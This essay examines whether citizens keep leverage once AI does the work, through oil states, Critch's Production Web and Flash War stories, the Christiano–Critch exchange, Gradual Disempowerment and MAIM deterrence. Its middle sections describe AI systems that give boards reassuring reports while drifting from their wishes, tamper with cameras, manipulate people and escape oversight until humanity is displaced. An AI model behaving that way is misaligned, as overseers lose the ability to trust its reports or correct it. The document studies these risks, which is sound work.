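Oil states offer a partial test of whether rival rulers would still court citizens, with money or with rights, once AI does the work. Their governments can earn a great deal without most of their citizens' work, and they compete with one another for territory, investors and influence.

Drago and Laine contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea, quoting the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI, lists Oman among the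 oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but that is hard to believe given Oman's health record.

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. They argue that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when rebels threaten to overthrow the whole system. Oman faced such rebels in its southern province of Dhofar in the 1960s and 1970s, and neighbouring South Yemen supported them. The sultan fought the rebels but also built schools and clinics. By backing people who could fight, a rival state had helped make ordinary Omanis worth courting. If the sultan could have fought the rebels with a cheap robot army, he might have built fewer schools and clinics.

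The Gulf monarchies mostly offer citizens money instead of rights. During the protests of early 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and Bahrain promised every family 1,000 Bahraini dinars. Bahrain's protesters wanted political change and stayed in the streets, so Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support the king against them, even though the Gulf monarchies competed with one another for investors and prestige.

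Rivalry once helped Kuwaitis regain rights. The emir suspended parliament in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, he needed Kuwaitis and foreign allies to support his return, and from exile he promised to restore parliament. Kuwaitis elected a new one in 1992. In 2024 a later emir suspended parliament again, for up to four years.

The Gulf also shows that work alone doesn't give people leverage. Foreigners make up roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but the state can deport strikers and recruit replacements. Citizens do far less of the work but receive most of the benefits. Von Knebel thinks rulers with automated economies might copy the Gulf states by providing basic services to secure their position. He suggests that such autocracies could be the most stable of all, because they would also have popular support.

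Drago and Laine think a richer and more unequal Norway is the best outcome to hope for if people's work loses its value. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, but it is an imperfect example because it held free elections long before it found oil and still taxes its people heavily. Their example of neglect, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is also imperfect. They cite its $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but these bring the government no revenue while they stay untapped, and decades of conflict also help explain the country's poverty.

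Political scientists still dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested, among other explanations, that low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for a say in government, and that oil-rich governments spend more on their security forces.

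In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with and without oil may differ in other ways that affect democracy. So they compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. Greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic, and in some tests it was associated with more democracy.

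In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data. They found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over income that foreign oil companies had kept. If that is correct, it matters who collects the money from AI. A government that owned the AI industry could resemble an oil monarchy. A government that let AI companies keep nearly all their profits would still need other taxpayers, though the companies might then become more powerful than the government.

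Drago and Laine expect AI to have a larger effect than oil. Oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, while AI could replace those people too, and it would never run out. In that respect, the danger is greater than the example of oil states suggests. But the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows that losing leverage as workers and taxpayers needn't lead to poverty.

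### A future with several developers

Laine had already imagined such a world in his February 2025 scenario, *A history of the future, 2025-2040*. In its first half, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others compete throughout. Free models stay less than a year behind these companies' models in the early years, and the United States and China race to build robots. Developers learn in time how to control their systems' goals, so people's troubles don't come from an AI revolt.

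In the scenario, workers lose their leverage slowly. Companies almost stop hiring new software engineers in 2026 but keep those they have. The people who lose out are few, young and unlikely to vote, so politicians largely ignore them. By the end of the decade, many office workers spend a few hours a day approving AI systems' decisions. Their employers keep them partly because nobody knows which of them are still essential, and partly because mass dismissals attract online mobs.

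Voters keep their influence for longer. In the months before the 2032 American election, robots replace about 100,000 workers. The Democrats offer retraining and more jobs in government and education. The Republicans promise ordinary people robots of their own, win narrowly, and pass the PROSPER Act in 2033. The act bars robotics companies from selling household services directly and gives that business to local firms, each limited to one district. Someone in Prescott, Arizona, can take out a government loan, buy ten plumbing robots and start a small business.

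Two parties have competed for voters whose labour is rapidly losing its value, which fits the point about elections. The law doesn't protect these voters for long. People with money and connections capture most of the local markets, and few people own anything that earns an income.

Competition between the two superpowers does more harm than good to their citizens. In 2034 China's leaders tell people to "eat bitterness" and hold living standards at about $37,000 a year while the state puts resources into robots. American leaders want calm at home mainly so they can continue the race. Officials in both countries worry less about an engineered plague, because the robots would keep the economy and the army running if most of the population died.

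Elsewhere, rulers with robot guards no longer fear revolt, and North Korea lets a large part of its population starve. When atrocities in Venezuela outrage the American public in 2036, the president removes the Venezuelan government with almost no effort. Public opinion can still move an American president, at least when acting is easy.

China's one-party government makes the most generous promise in the scenario, though no election or foreign rival forces it to. After the deaths in North Korea and a struggle inside the party, its leaders commit to the permanent existence of at least a billion Han Chinese. These people will be free to have children and will live about as well as someone who spent $40,000 a year in a rich country in 2025.

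In his comments on the scenario, Laine gives much of the credit to how leaders see themselves. He says Chinese leaders care about the continuity of their civilisation, and American leaders see themselves as lovers of freedom. He compares them to eighteenth-century Britons who opposed slavery partly because it offended their idea of themselves as a uniquely free people. One reader proposed writing such guarantees into law now, while they are easier to get. The promise covers only Han Chinese, so people outside the group the leaders identify with get nothing from it.

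By 2040 governments treat spending on people much like foreign aid, and can hardly justify devoting more than one per cent of their resources to it. World manufacturing output is over a thousand times its 2025 level. If public resources had grown as much, one per cent would still be ten times what all governments had in 2025, enough for people to live comfortably. But they would have no means of defending that one per cent against cuts. AI systems make practically all decisions, including those of executives who own companies on paper.

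Competition between companies does help voters indirectly. When a reader suggested that the AI companies would displace the American government, Laine replied that politicians are good at spotting threats to their power, and that there is only one government but several competing labs. Another reader thought superintelligence would follow within a year of the systems Laine describes for 2027 and 2028. At that speed, American voters would have no time to get even a PROSPER Act.

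### What might keep citizens necessary

A population that hates its rulers could be hard to govern even if robots did the policing. People can cut power lines, poison data and hide friends from the police. Von Knebel mentions a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Rebels with such weapons could make repression harder without winning, and a foreign rival might supply the weapons. But if the weapons were widespread, people who simply wanted to kill would get them too.

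A ruler will compare the cost of satisfying people with the cost of controlling them. Suppose unrest would destroy three per cent of national income a year. The ruler would benefit from paying people two per cent to prevent it, unless surveillance could prevent it for one per cent. AI-driven growth would make the payments easier to afford, but better AI would also make surveillance cheaper. The threat of unrest therefore protects citizens only while they can hide and organise.

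Votes and courts may outlast the economic conditions that produced them. Pensioners do little paid work and few could serve as soldiers, yet parties in rich democracies compete hard for their support because they vote. In Britain, both large parties have defended the "triple lock", a rule that raises the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. But elections still depend on officials who could refuse an order to cancel them.

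Britain's House of Lords, a less comforting example, drew its power partly from the wealth of landowners. Cheap imported grain reduced the value of their land from the 1870s, but the Lords kept their veto over legislation. In 1909 they used it to reject a budget that taxed land, and in 1911 Parliament removed most of the veto. A legal power may survive for a generation after its economic basis has weakened, especially if its holders don't use it against anyone stronger. Citizens could use such a delay to secure a permanent share of AI wealth, but only before rulers stopped needing officials and soldiers.

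Governments could also deliberately make citizens necessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest giving citizens keys to computing power. If each person held a secret code needed to run an equal part of the country's AI chips, companies would have to compete to rent these keys. Citizens who objected to a law could withhold their keys, as workers once withheld labour. In the contest above, the keys would raise the citizens' share by law, much as elections do.

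The scheme would be hard to protect. If 100 million people held keys and ten million went on strike, a tenth of the chips would stop, and a ruler with spare capacity might hardly notice. People short of money might sell their keys to a few buyers, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the early 1990s. Even if sales were banned, police could still demand people's keys.

A government with its own chip factories could also secretly make chips that need no key. A foreign rival would give it a strong reason to do so, because a state can respond faster if its weapons don't need its citizens' permission to run. Neither state could safely depend on its own people again until both had adopted keys and could inspect each other's chips.

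## Competition between firms as a reason to delegate

A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that keeps people in charge, even if neither company's owners wanted to give up control. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, built his Production Web story on this idea, and it is the most detailed version of the delegation claim for companies. The story led to a long argument between Critch and alignment researcher Paul Christiano about whether companies with obedient AI could escape their owners' control.

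### The Production Web

The story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Several technology companies use it to sell "management assistants", which read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

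Companies that don't delegate decisions to AI begin to lose business to those that do. Suppose a furniture maker takes a week to approve a timber supplier and its automated competitor takes an hour. The competitor will get most of the good contracts. Nobody orders the furniture maker to automate, but its owners can see that it will keep losing contracts if it doesn't.

The automated companies also do business with one another faster than they can with people. A small economy forms among companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can keep going without outside input. One of them develops an engineering version of the software, which can improve the management version. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers at these companies, who leave with very generous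 retirement packages. The companies sell people many goods at very low prices, so few people have reason to complain.

Oversight fails gradually. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their payments. Courts can do little, because American antitrust law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. The companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. A board that asks whether a new mine will poison a river gets a reassuring report, but a system aimed only at keeping the board from objecting would produce the same report.

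By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals don't include human survival, their plants are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone. They use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humanity dies out.

Citizens lose their leverage over these companies long before that ending, including their leverage as customers, because the companies can stay in business by selling to one another.

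*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story as an example of harm for which no particular group is accountable. In this version some companies insist that human workers must remain essential, and quickly fall behind because they can't match their competitors' prices. *TASRA* also changes the companies' goals. Each company roughly aimed to maximise production in its industry in the 2021 version, but now pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which its software learned by imitating human business leaders. This makes the story easier to believe, because plenty of executives want their companies to grow, while hardly anyone wants production for its own sake. The ending is also less certain. People might manage to shut the companies down, though this would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

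Their closest real example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. People later reversed the damage, and regulators made exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too quickly. The crash supports Critch's view that programs can together do something nobody chose, even when each program makes sense to its owner. But the pauses applied to every trader, so no firm lost business by slowing down. A common rule can let firms be cautious without losing out to competitors, as long as the regulator can see what is happening and has power over all of them.

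### Why it doesn't matter who goes first

Critch wrote several variants of the story with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

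The fastest variant takes little more than a year. A company promotes its new digital currency by giving away software that bargains automatically, and developers use it to build organisations that run themselves. By day 150 these organisations have deals with almost every major company. One of them hires about 100,000 carpenters to build free houses. Homeowners who might call for regulation receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses. This is courting, as described in earlier sections, and it works while citizens could still obstruct the organisations. Later, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories and divide it among themselves to avoid a fight. Power is still multipolar, but none of the three needs anything from people.

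Critch calls the pattern these stories share a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it carries on when someone disturbs part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, she catches up with the others, and the person at the front can change several times on the way. It may be easier to keep one of them away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else than by persuading her alone.

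In the Production Web, companies compete to produce more, faster. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers, and if one bank is slow, companies use a faster bank or do without banks. So if regulators closed one company or fixed its AI, the result would be the same. Critch suggests giving all the systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure. He doesn't know how much pressure would be tolerable in a given industry and says this needs more work. He applies the same idea to a "flash war" between countries with automated defences.

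The variants show that the order of events matters little if competitive pressure is strong enough. They don't show that the pressure is that strong, because they all assume that companies which resist automation soon fail or give in. One reviewer, who has everyone they mentor in alignment study the post, still found this assumption unconvincing, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to the changes. A water company with no local competitor has little reason to hurry, and some patients will pay extra to see a human doctor. Another reviewer thought that the biggest dangers come from AI systems with goals of their own, and that the post distracts from those dangers.

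Critch credits an earlier version of the idea to the blogger Scott Alexander. *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers include a mother who drives her child to football. Algorithms and robots then replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive. An automated investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing but no longer makes anything that people want.

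Alexander wasn't sure such an economy could come about. A company that buys only steel and makes mining robots could trade forever with one that buys only mining robots and makes steel, but he saw no reason for anyone to finance the pair. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and the original investors are all human. So he thought a closed loop would form only by accident, perhaps because a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from its final customers and each layer slightly misjudged what the next one wanted.

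Alexander arrived at this world by taking the assumptions of Hanson's *The Age of Em* and replacing most of the ems in the workforce, which are copied human minds that still want things for themselves, with machines that follow their programs. He didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

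### Christiano's objection

Alexander's remark about human investors is close to the objection Christiano made when Critch published his post. Christiano asked why, if each company's AI is aligned with its shareholders, the shareholders would lose control of it.

Christiano agreed that an aligned company would automate completely, join the network of automated trade and produce as efficiently as it could. But competition only forces the company to earn as much as its rivals do, and doesn't determine what happens to the earnings. A retired teacher with shares in an automated steel company could still collect her dividend and spend it on a holiday. Christiano asked Critch to name the point at which an aligned company would use its resources against the interests of people like her.

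Christiano found the later steps just as puzzling. An aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading and ask for help in avoiding disaster. If food or oxygen ran short, machines that worked for people would try as hard to secure them as they try to build factories. The machines in the story do neither. He concluded that they are misaligned in the ordinary sense, meaning that they know they could do much better for their owners and don't care.

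Another participant pointed out that even today, companies don't fully serve their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining another company they also own shares in. An AI that only tried to raise the share price could therefore harm the shareholders while following its instructions. Christiano's objection holds for a system that serves the shareholders' overall interests, which is harder to build than one that maximizes the share price.

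He also objected that competition between companies that care about people and companies that don't would remove the caring ones only if care were expensive.

### What it costs to care for people

Suppose the average owner saves and reinvests 99 per cent, while another saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest on human welfare. Christiano said that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. He gave no derivation, and the exact figure depends on what the owners spend from.

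One possibility is that they spend out of income, so that wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate. If the second owner saves a fraction s, then

fraction of the original share left = 10,000^(s/0.99 − 1).

With s = 0.95, the owner keeps about 69 per cent of the original share.

The other possibility is that everyone's wealth doubles in each period and the owners then spend part of the whole fortune. The average owner keeps 99 per cent of the doubled sum, so the economy grows by a factor of 1.98 per period and takes about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold. In that case

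fraction of the original share left = (s/0.99)^13.5,

which is about 57 per cent for the same owner.

| Owner saves | Share left, spending out of income | Share left, spending out of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 57% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 80% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

So Christiano's "about half" slightly overstates the loss in his own example. The owner who saves 95 per cent also becomes more than 5,000 times richer on either calculation. But the result depends heavily on the saving rate, and an owner who spent half would keep almost none of their original influence.

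Christiano expects the cost of care to be small and to shrink as a proportion of wealth, because people don't need 10,000 times as much food when the economy is 10,000 times as large. A fund that doubles in each period could spend five per cent of its wealth on people after the first doubling, and the same sum in every later period, and still always be at least 90 per cent as large as one that spent nothing. Christiano adds that taxes usually take far more than this from people who save a lot and give it to people who save little.

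A company could lose much more by keeping people in charge than by keeping them comfortable. Waiting for human approval may slow its growth every year, however large it gets. If its growth rate is a tenth lower than its rivals', it will have grown about 4,000-fold when they have grown 10,000-fold, and kept about 40 per cent of its original share. If approval halves its growth rate, it will have grown only 100-fold and kept one per cent. Owners could therefore still have enough money to feed everyone when waiting for human approval would leave their companies far behind their rivals.

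### The reply and the remaining dispute

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He worried about the earlier period, when companies are still deciding how closely to supervise their AI. In his account, the board at first meets regularly with the AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law might not allow one.

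He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A system that decided as its owners would wish 99.99 per cent of the time would still have only about an even chance of making 7,000 decisions without a mistake. Scattered mistakes needn't matter if someone corrects them, but they would matter if they all went in the same direction, for instance if each one slightly reduced human benefit in exchange for a little speed.

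Christiano saw the AI chief executive as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, not a borderline case, because it keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board wants. In his view, a system that serves its owners only while they check on it every day is misaligned. With an aligned system, the board could skip its meetings and still get roughly what it wanted.

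Critch then described two cultures, A and B, that both have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture within A starts to put efficient business ahead of those values. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of A or B, but it makes A more productive. By the time A threatens to dominate B, A's leaders can no longer suppress the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up.

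Christiano asked why the subculture would win. Its members could invest almost everything they earned, but the savings example suggests this advantage is small. They might use misaligned AI that more careful people would refuse to use, but then the problem would again be poor alignment. He also mentioned Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values can coordinate better than mixed ones.

Critch took up that suggestion. He said that when people in B want more influence, the easiest way to get it will often be to copy or invest in the subculture's companies. That creates more such companies, which find it easy to work together because they all want power. The subculture also has a reason to convince everyone else that it is harmless.

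Christiano answered that people would copy the subculture only if it was already better at gaining influence, which was what Critch had to explain. He agreed that it would have an advantage once it had reached that point. He also doubted that the companies would cooperate so well. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate the generous companies. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might still charge each other less if both gained from it. He planned to collect the remaining confusions in a new post, and the exchange ended without agreement.

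They did agree that competition would push companies towards automation and heavy investment, and that a world of many AI systems could end in catastrophe. Christiano had written a similar story, in which machines try to make everything look good to people in hindsight and end up tampering with the cameras people rely on. But he insisted that every machine in it was misaligned.

Christiano and Critch still disagree about how much a company loses by protecting human interests, and whether poor alignment causes that loss. Christiano thinks the loss is tiny once AI reliably does what its owners want, so he would work on alignment first. Critch thinks even companies with fairly well-aligned AI will gradually give up human control unless they can agree to stop, so he would work on ways to reach such agreements. Christiano has the better argument about the cost of supporting people, and Critch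 never gave a concrete reason for the subculture's first success. But Christiano's answer depends on AI that owners can safely leave unsupervised. Until they have it, a company can move faster by skipping supervision.

Governments could also step in. Carl Shulman, another participant, noted that the United States and its allies produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. These governments already regulate companies to prevent harms much less serious than human extinction. He argued that if their AI advisers gave them honest forecasts, they were few enough to negotiate with each other and rich enough to give up a great deal for safety. He accepted that this might change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers.

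Critch later became more pessimistic. In 2021 he saw at least a ten per cent chance that a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century. In his 2024 post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he put the chance that people lose control of an early AGI and die out at about 35 per cent, and gave another 50 per cent to a slower extinction in which automated industries displace the ones that serve people. These are personal estimates, not based on a calculation.

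Critch also changed his explanation, now blaming the slow extinction partly on people who accept that AI will replace humanity, for reasons that range from greed to contempt for the human race. Obedient AI would not protect against such people if they owned it. One commenter objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The commenter argued that they would mainly need to agree that the danger was real, and that AI could help them work that out in time if the decline took years. Another asked how industries that serve people could keep their political influence without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that people must keep some of that power to survive, and that they still have some as health care customers.

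### Owners and everyone else

In Christiano's scenario, the shareholders might keep control, but they are only part of the population. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares. A nurse who owns no shares has no vote, so even if the company's AI is perfectly aligned with the shareholders, she has to rely on their generosity or on taxes.

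Supporting everyone would be cheap in such a rich economy, so taxes could easily cover it. But the government would have to want to collect them and still be able to. In the variant with automated banks, countries compete for companies by relaxing their rules, and they might cut taxes too. Christiano thinks low-tax countries would gain on the others only very slowly, which would give voters time to respond if their votes still counted.

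Alexander hoped that governments and charities would give each citizen a few shares in the automated economy. Everyone would then be an owner, but small owners would fall behind large ones because they have to spend a larger part of their income. A billionaire can live on a tiny part of her income and reinvest the rest. Someone whose shares bring in just enough to live on has to spend it all, so her holding stays the same size while the economy grows 10,000-fold. Her fraction of the total, and of the votes that come with it, falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was.

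She could still live as well as before if prices stayed the same. If automated companies bid up the price of farmland and water, her income might no longer cover her food, even though every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. Christiano found no plausible version of a scenario in which a liveable environment becomes very expensive compared with the size of the economy. A law that paid citizens a fixed fraction of all company profits would protect them better than a handful of shares, because the payments would grow with the economy. But companies and their shareholders would have a growing reason to get the law repealed.

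## Competition between states as a reason to delegate

A government can end a race between companies by imposing the same rule on all of them, as American regulators did after the flash crash, but no higher authority can do this for a race between governments. If one army lets AI choose its targets and starts winning, opposing armies must copy it, find a defence or accept the disadvantage.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states which rely on people for defence, economic planning or regulation will lose ground to states that give AI more power. As AI does more of the work, the people who remain become the slowest part of the process. Governments may then make decisions without them, or remove them because they cause delays, errors and security risks. A state run this way gets little tax from its citizens and needs few of them as officials or soldiers,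 so it loses little by ignoring them.

The pressure to remove people grows as AI improves. Suppose a defence ministry takes 30 days to draft a plan and the minister takes two days to review it. A rival that drafts at the same speed but skips the review finishes about 7 per cent faster. If AI cuts the drafting to one hour in both countries, the ministry that keeps the review needs 49 hours and its rival needs one, even though the minister works as fast as before.

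This matters only where the outcome depends on speed. Two days of review make hardly any difference to a plan for an airbase, because the concrete needs weeks to harden, but two days may be far too long when responding to a cyberattack.

Much of this could happen while public services improve. Kulveit and colleagues imagine less crime, less petty corruption and elections that continue as usual. But politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. A parliamentary committee can question an official about a decision, but if an AI system made the decision, the committee might need a second system to explain it. The police could also predict and prevent protests.

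Rivalry is only one of the motives Kulveit and colleagues describe. Governments also want cheaper and more consistent administration, and rulers want obedient staff. An AI system under a ruler's control doesn't take bribes, build up its own following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Competition between states would speed up delegation and provide an excuse for it, but a world government with no rivals would still have these other motives.

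### Evidence from past threats

The last step of this account, in which states that need their citizens less treat them worse, has the best support. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the history of schooling, mass armies and oil states, though earlier sections showed that this evidence is mixed. The account's earlier steps have less support. The chapter on states gives no example of a country that fell behind others because people reviewed its decisions, and it tests none of its claims statistically.

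Competition also eliminates states much less often than it eliminates companies. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 states that ceased to exist between 1816 and 2000. Most were ended by force, but very few died violently after 1945. North Korea's government has survived decades of poverty. A country that kept people in charge might become less important but survive, unless AI made conquest easy again. Leaders may still give up a lot to avoid that decline, as the American president does in *AI 2027* when he overrides his voters for fear of losing to China.

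There is better evidence on the related question of whether foreign threats concentrate power at home. Douglas Gibler, a political scientist, argued in *Outside-In* (2010) that threats to a country's own territory have this effect. He reasoned that opposition parties find it hard to resist a government that is defending the homeland, and that the leader can use their support to weaken institutions that might block him. Gibler found that countries under greater territorial threat tended to have fewer veto players, the parties and offices whose consent a government needs to change policy.

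Other studies are consistent with this. Marc Hutchison and Gibler used surveys from 33 countries in *Political Tolerance and Territorial Threat* (2007) and found that people in countries whose territory was threatened were less willing to grant political freedoms to groups they disliked. In *Settled Borders and Regime Type* (2010), Gibler and Jaroslav Tir found that countries were more likely to become democratic after settling a border by peacefully transferring land.

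These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. A president who has already sidelined parliament might start a border dispute to justify it. Gibler's argument is also about threats to land. An American voter may be much less frightened by a Chinese data centre than a Pole or a Korean would be by an army across the border, so AI rivalry might centralise power less than his results suggest.

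Courts don't always restrain a government under threat. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), a study of six decades of rights cases by Lee Epstein and colleagues, found that the American Supreme Court was less likely in wartime to side with people claiming a right, though only in cases unrelated to the war. But when President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the court made him return them within two months. Aaron Friedberg argued in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that Americans' suspicion of big government limited how much the Cold War expanded the state's power.

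The steelworkers could strike because the army needed steel and the mills needed workers. Earlier wars also widened the vote in some countries, when rulers needed mass armies. Foreign threats have therefore given governments both a reason to bargain with citizens and an excuse to overrule them. If machines replaced soldiers and steelworkers, governments would have less reason to bargain but could still use foreign threats as an excuse.

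### Whether voters would let it happen

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic agreed that AI could concentrate power but doubted that people as a whole would lose it. The critic expected that AI systems would be honest enough for their owners to find out what they were doing, and that societies would not give them strong legal rights, especially property rights, before trusting their values. The critic also expected no world war so desperate that people thought it worth risking everything to win. Under those conditions, owners and politicians would notice when things were going badly and could change course.

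One of the paper's authors, replying in a personal capacity, largely accepted the three conditions but thought people could be disempowered anyway. A system can manipulate people without lying outright, and it can make decisions without legal rights if competition pushes people to give it authority. The prospect of war could keep that pressure high even if no war occurs. The author added that politicians already leave harmful systems in place, partly because they face bad incentives within their parties and between states.

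The critic still had doubts and asked what would stop a candidate from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the state built gold statues to its AI. They also asked for a concrete story, plausible at every step, in which AI systems ended up with the power and no group of people did. Christiano raised a similar objection to the Production Web. It is a good objection, because rich shareholders would presumably notice if machines stopped making anything for them. But most citizens would lose their leverage whether power went to machines or, as the critic thinks likely, to a few shareholders or a dictator.

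### The Flash War

The author's point about the prospect of war applies most directly to weapons, where a delay of minutes could be fatal. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells a short story called the Flash War about two countries, A and B. Each uses AI to monitor the other's weapons, which could be nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous machines, in the hope of deterring an attack.

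In the first version, the systems can attack without human approval. Each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and the enemy's allies if it detects an attack. A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone.

In the second version, each country appoints people to watch the system's output and publicly instructs them to retaliate in the same way if they perceive an attack. A's system malfunctions and gives one of the teams false information, and the resulting war again kills everyone.

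The story shows that having a person approve a decision is no protection if that person only passes on what the machine reports. In the second version, the officers' orders leave no room for doubt, and they have no other source of information. Because the story is fiction, it can't show how often a human would prevent a war.

Officers have sometimes recognized false warnings of nuclear attack. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he told his superiors it was a false alarm.

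The difference such people make could be large. Suppose each country's system has a one per cent chance each year of a false alarm that would start a war if nobody stopped it. The chance of war over 50 years is then

1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))^100,

where c is the share of false alarms that people catch. The exponent is 100 because there are two countries and 50 years.

| False alarms that people catch | Chance of war in 50 years |
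|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Half | 39% |
| Nine in ten | 10% |

Officers who always act on what the screen shows belong in the first row, along with the fully automatic system. To reach the last row, a country has to give its officers separate sensors, enough time to check them, and permission to disagree with what the screen shows.

Rivalry works against all of these. Faster weapons leave an officer less time to decide. Permission to disagree weakens deterrence, because an enemy who thinks the officer may refuse has less to fear. A government could therefore keep a person in the role to reassure the public while taking away the discretion that made the person useful. The same can happen in civilian work. An official who has to approve 400 AI decisions on welfare claims in a day will have about a minute for each.

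Critch says both versions happen because the two countries deter major threats with major threats. More reliable detectors would make the disaster less likely, but the distrust and the lack of any way to de-escalate would remain. A slower war would give others more time to make peace, but he imagines one in which each side reluctantly keeps building deadlier robots until nobody is left.

### Equal rivals and the threat of sabotage

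The two countries in the Flash War have roughly equal AI capabilities, but this parity doesn't save them. Some strategists still want to preserve parity between the great powers because they fear what one would do if it got far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that proposed giving citizens keys to computing power, predicts that states will preserve parity by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects.

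The proposed doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to build an AI system that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. They would first use spies to follow its progress. Then they might attack its computers, disrupt its chip supply or damage its equipment. As a last resort, they could fire conventional missiles at its data centres and power stations. A state that expected this would have less reason to try to build such a system.

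Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such deterrence could be stable, but only if states maintain it carefully. They suggest that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and open them to more outside observation. An attack would then be easier to avoid and would kill fewer people.

MAIM also relies on threats for deterrence, so a false alarm could start a conflict. But it allows for more gradual escalation than the Flash War. A state that misreads a rival's intentions can begin by disabling a few servers, and the rival can explain itself before anyone fires a missile. A greater weakness is that nobody knows which project would produce a decisive advantage, or when. States might provoke the war they wanted to avoid if they attacked too early, or find the rival no longer vulnerable if they waited too long.

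Parity might also make rivals compete harder. In the contest model from an earlier section, two equal rivals each spent 25 coins on a prize worth 100. Suppose instead that one of them gets a times as much from each coin. If V is the value of the prize, then

spending per rival = V × a/(1 + a)².

| Leader's advantage | Each rival spends | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50% |
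| Twofold | 22 | 67% |
| Fourfold | 16 | 80% |
| Tenfold | 8 | 91% |

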